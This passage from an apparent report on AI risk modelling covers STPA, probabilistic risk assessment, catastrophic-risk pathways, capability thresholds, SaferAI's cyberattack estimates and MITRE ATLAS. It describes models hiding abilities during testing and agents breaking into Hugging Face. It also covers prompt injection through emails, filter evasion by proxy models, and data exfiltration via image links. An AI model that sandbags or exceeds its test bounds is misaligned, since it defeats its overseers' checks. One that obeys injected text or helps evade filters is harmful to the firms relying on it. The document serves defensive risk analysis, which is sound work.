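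In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to a calendar agent that resembles the email assistant. The agent lists events, changes them and emails people about the changes. In their example, which involves no attacker, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The agent moves a meeting that clashes with it and emails her colleagues the reason. From this case they derived the requirement that notifications leave out private details unless the user allows them. They then turned it into a rule that software outside the model can enforce: no email may contain event details that should be kept private from its recipient.

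They then described the agent and its tools in Alloy, a formal language whose software can search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found leaks when the agent ran without the rules, but none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell the participants while following them. This result is stronger than most in the field, though it applies to a description of the agent, not a working product. It also requires every piece of data to be labelled correctly, which is hard for an assistant that reads whatever strangers send it.

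### A stop command that comes too late

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to *frontier AI*, the most capable models. They studied a coding agent used inside the company that developed it, where it can change the company's own software. The company is a composite based on what real developers have published. It already has reasonable safeguards: it monitors its agents, has people review their code, and restricts what at least some agents can run.

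They defined six losses and eight hazards, and worked through one hazard, in which the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. One unsafe control action that leads to this hazard is ordering an agent to shut down only after it has produced something harmful. They give two general explanations for the late order. The oversight team may see the problem but take too long to decide, or the warning may get stuck in a queue or be lost before it reaches anyone who can act. Nothing has broken in either case, and testing the model alone would reveal neither problem. One of their sources, published by OpenAI in March 2026, put the delay in reviewing the company's own coding agents at 30 minutes, which is long enough for an agent to do a great deal.

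The missing warning resembles OpenAI's missed signals before the Hugging Face break-in. The staff who let the tests continue fit another standard pattern in STPA, in which a controller has a wrong picture of the system. Patterns this general would fit many incidents, so the match is weak evidence that the method predicts anything, but it does suggest that the method directs attention to the right part of the company.

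Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. In one, they checked published safety frameworks for gaps and found a named role with authority to expand a model's use inside the company but none with authority to restrict it, although such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. In the other, they looked for ways that ordinary work weakens good controls. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff remove alerts that never catch anything, and a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code tends to confirm what the agent says it did.

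They did not confirm that any of this happens at a real company, and declined to rank their findings without internal data. STPA also needs a fairly clear account of who controls what. Barrett and colleagues limited their framework to a simple arrangement and left systems with several AI agents or no single controller for later work. That gap is already important, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were numerous and shared their discoveries.

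### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

An analyst with several hundred scenarios needs a way to compare them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-part method, adapted from a practice that became prominent during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power.

The assessor first looks for hazards related to each *aspect* of the AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge, and what its surroundings allow it to do. Some hazards come from competence, when the system is good at something harmful, and others from incompetence, when it fails at something people rely on. She then traces a pathway between each hazard and a harm in society, working in both directions, and notes anything that could amplify the harm. The spreading message, for example, would do more harm if many firms used the same model, because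 a text that works on one assistant could work on all of them. She then places each scenario in broad bands of severity and likelihood, because nobody knows enough to give exact numbers, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

The method assumes that the hazards lie near aspects that someone can list, and that people can put an event they have never seen into roughly the right band. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs, and they accept that no current method can guarantee safety. The written assumptions may be the most useful product, because later readers can identify which one turned out to be wrong.

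Touzet and colleagues looked at how five fields, including nuclear power and aviation, use such methods. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study combined fault trees and event trees to model accidents at nuclear plants and estimate how likely they were. Four years later, at Three Mile Island, equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that had been hard to predict with the older style of analysis. Regulators still use that older style too. They give a plant's designers a fixed set of severe accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe together with the worst single failure of a safety system, and the designers must show that the plant would cope, however unlikely the accident is. Aircraft manufacturers similarly look for hazards and judge their likelihood, but must also prove that an aircraft can climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off.

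Touzet and colleagues note that regulators in such fields often make risk modelling compulsory. They conclude that AI needs both kinds of analysis, the wide survey of what might happen and the fixed test that a system must pass. They think the fixed test will be hard to apply to AI because nobody designs a model part by part, so nobody can prove much about it. They call for research into systems that people can verify.

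That is true of the model but less true of the program around it. The email assistant's developers could assume a fixed accident, in which the model obeys the stranger completely, and show that no copy of his message leaves the firm. They wouldn't need to know how often the model obeys. Doshi and colleagues checked rules of this kind. The approach doesn't help when the harm lies in the assistant's ordinary output, such as bad advice to the employee.

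### Six pathways to catastrophe

The same approach is harder to apply to larger harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each of six commonly discussed risks as a hazard, an event and a consequence, and adds a historical analogue.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Analogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model with relevant abilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death | US anthrax letters, 2001 |
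| Cyber offence | A model that can hack | A cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure and supply chains | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | The AI makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction | Military coup in Chile, 1973 |
| Gradual loss of control | AI with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy | US stock market "flash crash", 2010 |
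| Environmental | Energy-hungry data centres | More use of high-carbon energy | Environmental harm | Ozone loss from refrigerants |
| Geopolitical | A tense international situation | Almost anything | War | The Cold War |

A chain's quality is easiest to judge from its middle. The first two rows have events that a defender can picture and try to prevent at several points. In the last row, the event could be anything, so a defender has no particular place to put a barrier. Chin therefore suggests managing relations between countries. The pathway for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction. Chin explains that people who worry about this risk tend to argue that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence, and so spend less effort on how it would happen. Even if that argument is right, it gives an analyst few intermediate steps to watch for.

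The analogues also vary in how well they fit AI. The anthrax attack killed five people and required an expert with advanced equipment, so it is a fair starting point for asking what AI would change. The coup in Chile shows that an established government can fall quickly to a determined group with other aims, but that group was made up of humans. Chin acknowledges that each pathway is one of many possible and that he does not estimate probabilities.

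### Thresholds in place of incidents

In most industries, people tighten the rules after an accident. For a harm that must not happen even once, AI developers use a test result as the trigger instead. They commit in advance to add safeguards or stop if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how this works at the Forum's members, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

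The developers begin with threat models. Some start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI could make it easier. Others start from what a model can do and ask how someone could misuse it. They work out the steps in each scenario by consulting experts and running workshops and tabletop exercises. This method suits a risk if AI makes it worse than existing tools do, the harm would be severe and either fast or irreversible, and there is a credible route to it. The Frontier Model Forum admits that developers have limited evidence about whether such routes are credible.

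Google DeepMind, whose parent company is a member, has used scenarios in this way to choose what to measure. In 2025 work described by Touzet and colleagues, DeepMind's Rodriguez and colleagues selected representative cyberattacks, found the steps that hold attackers up most, and measured how far AI reduces the cost of those steps. Speeding up a step that was already easy helps attackers little, so testing every step equally would waste a developer's effort.

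The commitments use two kinds of threshold. An *enabling capability threshold* marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Once a model crosses it, an *acceptable deployment threshold* sets the standard that safeguards must meet before release, and a similar threshold can apply to further training. The email assistant's developers could set similar thresholds on a small scale. If the assistant copies a planted message to another test mailbox, they would stop it from sending mail without approval until they had added new safeguards and repeated attempts to get a message through had failed.

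Whether a model is found to cross a threshold depends on the test used, and Touzet and colleagues warn that a model may hide its abilities during testing. Developers also have to decide what to compare a model with. Some use the level of risk at a fixed date, while others consider only how much risk their model adds to what is already available. The Forum notes that the first approach may put a careful company at a disadvantage and that the second permits "risk creep", in which each release looks acceptable compared with the one before.

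A commitment that takes effect when test results come in would have been too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because the harm happened during the test.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI now calls for scenarios too. It asks the companies that sign it to carry out systemic risk modelling, which it defines, as quoted by Chin, as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk from a model could materialise. Its drafters avoided the term "threat modelling" because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. According to Chin, the risks the Code names are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Carlucci and colleagues find this description too incomplete to guide consistent oversight, and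 two companies could model quite different things under that heading.

### Scenarios nobody thought of

A scenario can include only what its writers were able to imagine. Chin picked his six risks because people already discuss them. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

A structured method is the usual remedy. STPA requires the analyst to ask what happens if each order comes late, including orders she would never have worried about. Carlucci and colleagues report that all three of their methods produced findings that analysis of the model alone would not have. This is believable, but they were comparing an analysis of the company with an analysis of the model. Their study was not designed to show whether a thoughtful engineer with no method would have found the same things.

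Software can search more combinations than people can. The search by Doshi and colleagues covered sequences of tool calls that nobody had written down, but it looked only for violations of rules that people had specified, so somebody still had to think of the loss. Language models can also suggest losses and scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to propose candidates and another to group them, and they warn that this may skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds hazards that the usual analysis misses, such as a tampered system description that misdirects the analysis.

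Another remedy, recommended by Nancy Leveson, the engineer most closely associated with STPA, is to try to show that a system is unsafe. Many AI developers are adopting *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Touzet and colleagues cite Leveson's criticism that people who set out to show safety tend to look for evidence of it. Authors can also make the opposite mistake and keep a vivid scenario that isn't credible. Carlucci and colleagues reported dropping two of their scenarios, one because the company's ordinary safeguards made it unrealistic. More authors should report the scenarios they drop, since readers can't otherwise tell whether the remaining ones were scrutinized.

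None of these remedies makes a list of scenarios complete, and there is little evidence that they improve it much. Still, a partly wrong scenario can be useful. A company that planned only for thieves would not have expected OpenAI's agents, but removing exposed login credentials to keep thieves out would also have closed one of the agents' routes. An analyst who can't list every scenario can at least put barriers on the steps that many of them share.

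## Estimating likelihood without a record of events

A scenario sets out the steps to a harm, but an analyst also needs to know how often anyone is likely to complete them. A firm that expected the spreading message to get through once a month would treat it very differently from one that expected it once a decade. With no past outbreaks to count, the analyst can draw inferences from their absence, or estimate the likelihood of each step and combine the results.

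### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers send the email assistant 300 hostile messages and it passes none of them on. If the trials are independent and the assistant has the same chance p of passing on each message, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300. The *95% upper bound* is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For n clean trials it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A perfect score in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%.

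Showing that an event is very rare takes an impractical number of trials. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Showing this from flying alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Historical evidence also gives loose bounds. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how common they can be, but 30 years without one would still be consistent with a chance of about 10% a year.

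Even these bounds hold only if the trials are independent and identical. If the developer replaces the model after 250 of the 300 trials, the new model has only 50 clean trials and the bound rises to 6%. Sending the same message 300 times is closer to one trial than to 300, since a model that ignores it once will probably ignore it again.

The bound can fail when an attacker chooses which messages to send. Suppose one hostile wording in 200 works on the assistant. Testers who try 300 wordings at random have a 22% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who tries 500 on his own copy of the assistant has a 92% chance of finding at least one. Once he finds one, he sends only that wording. The firm's failure rate may then be close to 100%, even though the testers' arithmetic was correct for the messages they sent.

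### Multiplying the steps

*Decomposition* means estimating each step of a scenario and multiplying the estimates. For the spreading message, the firm might receive 200 attempts a year (all numbers here are invented). Each message has a 0.3 chance of getting past the filter, the model then has a 0.2 chance of following it, and the assistant then has a 0.05 chance of sending a copy to another firm. Multiplying these gives 0.6 expected successes a year, or about a 45% chance of at least one in any given year if successes occur independently.

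Each probability must assume that the earlier steps succeeded. The 0.2 is the chance that the model follows a message that has already passed the filter, and an attacker who can get past the filter probably also writes better instructions. Measuring it on ordinary hostile messages would therefore give too low an estimate.

Suppose each of the three probability estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of 3, which is an error of about 1.1 on a natural-log scale. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the combined error is about 1.9, or a factor of 6.7. The estimate of 0.6 a year then becomes a range from about 0.09 to 4 a year. If each factor of 3 marks a 90% range, the average over the possibilities is nearly twice the central estimate, because the range extends much further above 0.6 than below it.

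Errors with a common cause don't partly cancel the way independent errors do. If the analyst has underestimated how skilled attackers are, all three of her probabilities are too low. In the worst case, the three error factors multiply to 27, and the range widens to between 0.02 and 16 a year.

She may also have left out a route. Suppose attackers send another 200 hostile messages a year as calendar invitations, which don't go through the mail filter. With the same chances for the other two steps, these add 2 successes a year and bring the total to 2.6, more than four times the original estimate. Better estimates of the three probabilities would not have revealed the missing route.

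### Asking experts

The firm can test how often the model follows a hostile message, but it has to rely on someone's judgement to estimate the number of attempts next year. The evidence available to experts varies by field. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cybersecurity experts, who can draw on decades of breach reports and vulnerability records, with biosecurity experts, who have to reason about attacks that have not occurred.

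*Expert elicitation* is a structured way of collecting such judgements. Many studies use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn what the others think and answer again. Murray and colleagues use a version called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate:

1. The organisers define the quantity precisely and give the experts the available evidence, including how often similar events have happened.
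2. Each expert works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the first two. She also gives her reasons.
3. The experts discuss their answers, with a facilitator who questions the reasoning.
4. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
5. The organisers combine the second answers.

Asking for the extremes and a level of confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence. It also lets the organisers fit a probability curve to each expert's answer.

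Precise definitions are hard to write. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, described its levels of severity in detail. A pilot showed that $10 billion was too low a floor for a "catastrophic" financial loss, because existing estimates already put current damage above it. Without the pilot, experts could have given the same label to losses they considered quite different.

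The way the organisers combine answers can change the result. Suppose two experts estimate the probability of each of three steps, and one gives 0.5 for every step while the other gives 0.1. If the organisers average the answers step by step, they get 0.3 for each step and 0.027 overall. If they first multiply each expert's own answers, they get 0.125 and 0.001, which average 0.063. The second result is more than double the first because the method accounts for experts who are pessimistic about one step tending to be pessimistic about the others. Murray and colleagues also account for this, by taking all the values in any one calculation from a single expert chosen at random.

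### Bayesian networks and simulation

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of events in which an arrow runs from each event to those that depend on it. Each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. The fault tree for the spreading message translates easily into one. When every step is necessary, the probabilities multiply. When any one of several independent routes is enough, the chance of success is 1 minus the chance that all the routes fail. If a hostile message has a 0.3 chance of reaching the prompt through a summary and a 0.1 chance of reaching it through a later search, the combined chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.37.

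A network can also represent a shared cause. The analyst can add the attacker's skill as a separate event, with arrows to both the filter and the model's response, so that greater skill raises the chance of success at both steps. Analysts usually account for routes nobody has thought of with a *leak term*, a small probability that the event happens through a cause missing from the diagram. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they have not included every route.

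Each refinement requires more estimates. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Most current models assume the quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. A standard network also can't contain a loop, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

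*Monte Carlo simulation* shows how uncertainty in the network's estimates affects the result. A computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity from its probability curve, calculates the result and repeats this, usually thousands of times, to build a distribution of results. For the spreading message, if the errors are independent and each factor of 3 is treated as a 90% range, about a third of the results would exceed one success a year. A firm may find that more useful than the single figure of 0.6. More draws make the distribution smoother, but they can't correct a bad estimate or add a missing route.

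### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, applied these methods to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). To choose the nine, the team combined types of attacker, target and attack, then kept combinations that were realistic, historically common and likely to become worse with AI. They range from invoice fraud by an amateur, through ransomware against small and large companies, to sabotage of power utilities and espionage by the most capable states.

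The expected annual loss for each scenario, in dollars, was the product of four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success was split into steps taken from ATT&CK's 14 tactics, and a tactic was kept only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail.

SaferAI began with baselines for attackers who get no real help from AI, using police and government data, security companies' reports, media coverage and past cases. One expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews catch errors, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and one set of numbers.

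To estimate what AI adds, the researchers needed a measure of how capable the AI is. They used two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For each quantity, they chose one benchmark and picked five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they asked what the quantity would be if attackers had an AI that could do that task but nothing harder. The answers can be used to estimate the risk from a future AI based on its benchmark scores.

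Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. It had ten quantities to estimate, so each expert had to give up to 50 sets of answers. The experts answered in two rounds, and between rounds they held a discussion led by people with strong forecasting records. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the role of five invented security specialists. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

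In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. An AI able to do every task in the benchmarks raised it much further. The largest increase from 2025's AI was in fraud by amateurs. The main cause of the increase varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. SaferAI also looked for signs that AI lets attackers target bigger victims, and found no clear evidence of this for ransomware and mixed evidence for infrastructure.

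The two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large companies, are a reason for caution about the method. Expected losses fell in both, and the explanation in the language model's output was that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. As in the spreading-message example, a long upper tail raises an average, so cutting it off lowers the average even if the central estimate stays the same. Some of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from how the model expresses uncertainty.

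SaferAI could compare the human and machine estimates on the one scenario that both had covered. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. These estimates are multiplied together to calculate total risk, so the increase in risk that the humans expected could be more than ten times the language model's. The language model also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could do a harder task, although its instructions specified that such an AI could do all the easier tasks too.

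Murray and colleagues conclude that the language models' estimates may be systematically too low. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which compared other language models with SaferAI's human panels, suggests that the direction of the error depends on the model. For counts in the ransomware scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans of how much a highly capable AI would help attackers, while GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to the humans'.

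The human experts are not a reliable standard either. Sensible ranges would be wider where an expert's answer is further from everyone else's, but the correlation between width and distance varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts. One expert estimated a quantity with AI at a third of its baseline value, apparently by overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI.

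SaferAI acknowledges many limitations. Attackers publish little about their work, especially their failures, and victims often keep quiet. The models assume that defenders don't respond, that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, and that each step either succeeds or fails completely. They also handle rare, enormous losses badly. Neither benchmark measures social engineering (deceiving people), so the benchmarks are a poor fit for the scenario with the largest increase.

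The most serious limitation for a risk without precedent is the baseline. If nobody currently attempts an attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero can't estimate how many there will be once AI makes the attack possible. Murray and colleagues call this a different problem from estimating a relative change, and say that attacks nobody has conceived of would require another approach. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they offer mainly for comparisons and for others to correct.

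### Does finer decomposition help?

SaferAI could have asked its experts directly for the annual loss, but Murray and colleagues give good reasons for asking smaller questions. A narrow question is easier to think about, a step can be matched to a benchmark, and the results show which steps hold attackers back. They also describe two drawbacks. An expert who estimates the chance that a state gets into a network can allow for methods that no diagram includes, whereas organisers who split the question up have to choose the methods and will miss some. The experts may also picture different attacks as they answer, so that the combined answers describe an attack nobody had in mind.

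Experts who are asked directly can also account for reactions that SaferAI's models leave out. An expert estimating next year's losses can consider that a profitable attack will attract imitators and that victims who lose enough money will improve their defences. It is unknown whether experts do this well, and if they disagree, it is hard to tell why.

Some evidence suggests that decomposition helps, though most of it comes from easier problems. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews experiments in which people made more accurate forecasts after separating a series of past figures into parts such as trend and seasonal pattern. Unprecedented risks have no such series to separate.

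*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) is closer to the subject, because its forecasts were about what opponents would do. Participants gave a direct probability, worked through the parts of the question, and could then revise their original answer. Most (69%) kept their original answer. Among those who changed it, the average Brier score improved by 0.05. (The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better.) This gain is modest and comes only from participants who chose to revise. They did so by reconsidering their overall judgement after thinking about the parts, so the result is not direct evidence that multiplying the parts gives a better answer.

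*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a forecasting procedure that uses decomposition in that more cautious way. One AI agent writes up to five smaller questions, and others answer them without knowing the main question. The answers then inform a separate forecast on the main question instead of being multiplied together. The final forecaster can therefore allow for correlations and for routes to the outcome that the smaller questions miss, but there is no explicit calculation for others to check.

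SaferAI does not report any test comparing decomposed estimates with direct ones for its scenarios. Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment by asking some experts for a direct estimate and others for the component estimates, using a kind of attack common enough to check the results a year later. Until someone does this, the main reason to break AI risks into fine detail is that it shows where the risk comes from, which is valuable even if the total is no more accurate.

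### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics usually object that such estimates are falsely precise. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that detailed models are worth building when the data are so poor, because small changes in weak assumptions can produce large changes in the result. They also warned that a model covering only some of the possible scenarios may give a lower bound on the risk, whereas showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound. SaferAI's figures may not even be lower bounds, because they assume that defenders do not adapt and that attackers have full access, which pushes the estimates up.

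A deeper objection is that nobody can check the numbers, whereas insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods. Jackson and colleagues accept that a risk model cannot be shown to be valid without testing it against outcomes, but the purpose of these models is to avoid those outcomes. The concession is significant because several of them, including Murray, also built SaferAI's models.

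Defenders reply that decisions imply numbers even when nobody states them. Suppose a firm that cares only about average cost refuses to spend $20,000 a year on a barrier that would prevent a $1 million loss. It is acting as though the loss will happen less than once in 50 years. This is right, but it shows only that the firm can't avoid making a judgement, and an experienced manager's guess might still be better than the output of a network with ten doubtful inputs.

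The stronger defence is that people can correct a number. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If damage doesn't rise in the following years, the model's makers have to re-examine it, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is almost impossible to refute. People can also correct broad bands, like those in Wisakanto and colleagues' method, if an event turns out to belong in a different one. Touzet and colleagues point out that the UK's National Risk Register uses bands to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

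Correcting forecasts against events works well for phishing and ransomware, which happen often enough to check a forecast within a year or two. For a catastrophe that would happen at most once, researchers can check only parts of the forecast. They can test how often an AI model follows hostile instructions, and they can vary each input to the forecast to see which ones matter. Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several risk models on different assumptions and looking for conclusions that hold in all of them, such as the ranking of possible precautions.

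Errors that would make an estimated total useless often leave the ranking of defences unchanged. For the spreading message, an improved filter that let through half as many messages would cut 0.6 successes a year to 0.3, while an approval step that stopped nine outgoing copies in ten would cut them to 0.06. The approval step would leave one-fifth as many successes as the filter whether the true starting rate is 0.09 or 4 a year, and its advantage would be larger if attackers also used calendar invitations, which the filter doesn't check. Whether the approval step is worth the employees' time still depends on the starting rate.

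## What a catalogue entry contains, and the kinds of catalogue

SaferAI needed a list of steps before it could estimate the chance that a cyberattack succeeds, and it took that list from ATT&CK. Any analyst who borrows from a catalogue also adopts its makers' decisions about what counts as a step, who counts as an attacker and how much evidence an entry needs. Those decisions differ considerably between catalogues, even when several use the same terms, such as "prompt injection".

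MITRE publishes all of ATLAS as one text file, so anyone can examine its structure. The July 2026 version, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains tactics, techniques, *mitigations* (defences) and case studies. A separate part of the file records which tactic each technique serves, which technique each sub-technique belongs to, and which mitigations work against each technique.

### The sixteen tactics

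MITRE arranges the tactics roughly in the order of an attack. Each has several techniques, of which the table gives one.

| | Tactic | The attacker's aim | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Learn about the target from outside | Find out which documents the AI searches |
| 2 | Resource Development | Prepare tools, accounts and text | Write a prompt that gets past the defences |
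| 3 | Initial Access | Get into the system | Send a phishing message |
| 4 | AI Model Access | Reach the model itself | Use a product that has the model inside |
| 5 | Execution | Make the system run hostile instructions | Inject a prompt |
| 6 | Persistence | Keep the foothold | Plant instructions in an agent's memory |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | Gain more permissions | Use an agent's tools |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | Hide text in the colour of the background |
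| 9 | Credential Access | Steal names and passwords | Find passwords in documents the AI can search |
| 10 | Discovery | Learn about the system from inside | Get the model to reveal its standing instructions |
| 11 | Lateral Movement | Move to other parts of the system | Reuse a stolen access token |
| 12 | Collection | Gather what is worth taking | Pull data through an agent's tools |
| 13 | AI Attack Staging | Tailor the attack to this model | Train a copy of the model to practise on |
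| 14 | Command and Control | Direct the systems already taken over | Make the victim's machine connect to the attacker's |
| 15 | Exfiltration | Get the data out | Hide data in the web address of an image |
| 16 | Impact | Disrupt, damage or discredit | Corrupt a dataset until nobody trusts it |

Fourteen of the sixteen ATLAS tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. ATLAS adds the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, because someone attacking a model can do much of the work without breaking into anything, for example by querying a public product or training a copy of the model at home. MITRE notes that defenders have trouble countering offline preparations.

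The order of the tactics is a convenience, and attacks need not follow it. AI Attack Staging is listed thirteenth, after Lateral Movement (moving around inside the target's systems), but an attacker who trains a copy of the target's model at home may do so before contacting the target. Attackers also skip tactics, and one technique can serve several. For example, MITRE lists the use of an agent's tools under Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement.

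### The entry on prompt injection

The entry called LLM Prompt Injection (LLM stands for large language model) has the identifier AML.T0051. The identifier matters because people use "prompt injection" loosely, whereas two companies that exchange reports about AML.T0051.001 know they mean the same paragraph of the same file.

That paragraph is the description. In the main entry, it defines prompt injection and adds that an attacker can use it to gain a first foothold, get past the model's defences or issue privileged commands, with effects that can last a whole session.

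The *platforms* field lists the kinds of system the technique applies to, here generative AI and agentic AI. The other possible values are predictive AI, for systems that classify or forecast, and "enterprise", for a company's ordinary computers. A team that runs only a fraud detector can filter the entry out.

The *maturity* field grades the evidence for a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as Feasible if it works in research, Demonstrated if it works in an exercise on a realistic system, and Realized if an attacker has used it. LLM Prompt Injection is Realized, as is its sub-technique Direct, in which the attacker is the user. Its other two sub-techniques, Indirect and Triggered, are only Demonstrated. In a triggered injection, the instructions stay inactive in the victim's system until a user's action or some other event activates them.

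Someone who reads only the main entry would conclude that real attackers have used messages like the stranger's invoice email. In the July file, MITRE claims real-world use only for attacks that users make directly on a model. The sub-techniques also overlap. The stranger's sentence reaches the model in an email, which makes it Indirect, and takes effect when the employee asks for a summary, which arguably makes it Triggered. If two firms label such attacks differently, adding up their reports won't give a useful count.

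MITRE links prompt injection to a single tactic, Execution, which it defines as running malicious code. The fit is a little awkward because a prompt injection may be a sentence of plain English, but the choice is sensible, since a model that follows a sentence is doing much the same thing as a computer that runs a program. Because Execution is the only tactic linked, an analyst who looks up the techniques for Initial Access will not find prompt injection, even though its description calls it a possible way in.

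Many entries also have a link to the matching technique in ATT&CK. Phishing has one, and LLM Prompt Injection does not.

The mitigations need more careful reading, because some would help much more than others against the stranger. MITRE links the entry to access controls on the model, guardrails (filters around the model), guidelines (standing instructions to it), alignment training, logging, validation of what passes in and out of an agent's tools, and red-teaming (authorised practice attacks). Each link has a sentence explaining how the defence is supposed to help. Access controls don't stop the stranger, because he only has to send an email and never logs in. Logging records what happened but doesn't prevent it. Guidelines and alignment training make the model less likely to obey him, which is useful, but the company still depends on the model's judgement. Validation is the most promising,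 partly because MITRE says it should happen outside the agent, as it does when a program refuses to send files to unapproved addresses.

MITRE does not link its prompt injection entry to two defences that would help a good deal. One is restricting an agent's tools once untrusted data has entered the prompt, which is close to the rule David C likes, and the other is having a person approve the agent's actions. MITRE has entries for both, but links them to techniques that misuse an agent's tools. This is reasonable, since both defences limit what happens after a model follows injected instructions and neither stops it from following them. Still, a developer who looks up prompt injection will miss them unless she also looks up the later steps of the attack.

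### How a case study is built

Each ATLAS case study describes a sequence of techniques. Its header gives the actor, the target, the date and the type of event, which MITRE classifies as either an *incident* or an *exercise*. In one incident, two people in China fooled the facial recognition service of Shanghai's tax office, sent invoices through the tax system from a fake company and collected $77 million. In one exercise, researchers at Skylight Cyber found that adding a particular string of text to the end of malicious files got them past an AI malware detector.

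MITRE's ATLAS catalogue can label a case an incident even when the actor was a researcher. Clearview AI, which makes a facial recognition tool, had set up its private code repository so that anyone could register an account. A researcher from the security firm spiderSilk got in and found working credentials, along with keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples. MITRE labels this an incident, but describes the part most relevant to AI, corrupting the model through its training data, as something a bad actor could have done. Counting criminal attacks in ATLAS therefore requires reading the full entries as well as their headers.

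After the header come the steps of the attack in order. Each has a tactic, a technique and a short account of what the attacker did, which is a procedure in MITRE's vocabulary. A useful example is an attack on Proofpoint, a company that sells an email filter. Researchers found that they could learn enough about the filter to write malicious emails that it would let through. Divided up in the manner of ATLAS, the attack comes to roughly four steps:

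1. The researchers collected the scores that the filter gave to emails (tactic: Discovery; technique: Discover AI Model Outputs).
2. They used the scores to train a copy of the filter (AI Attack Staging; Create Proxy AI Model).
3. They studied the copy to learn what wording would earn a good score (AI Attack Staging; Craft Adversarial Data).
4. They wrote malicious emails in that wording, and the real filter passed them (Impact; Evade AI Model).

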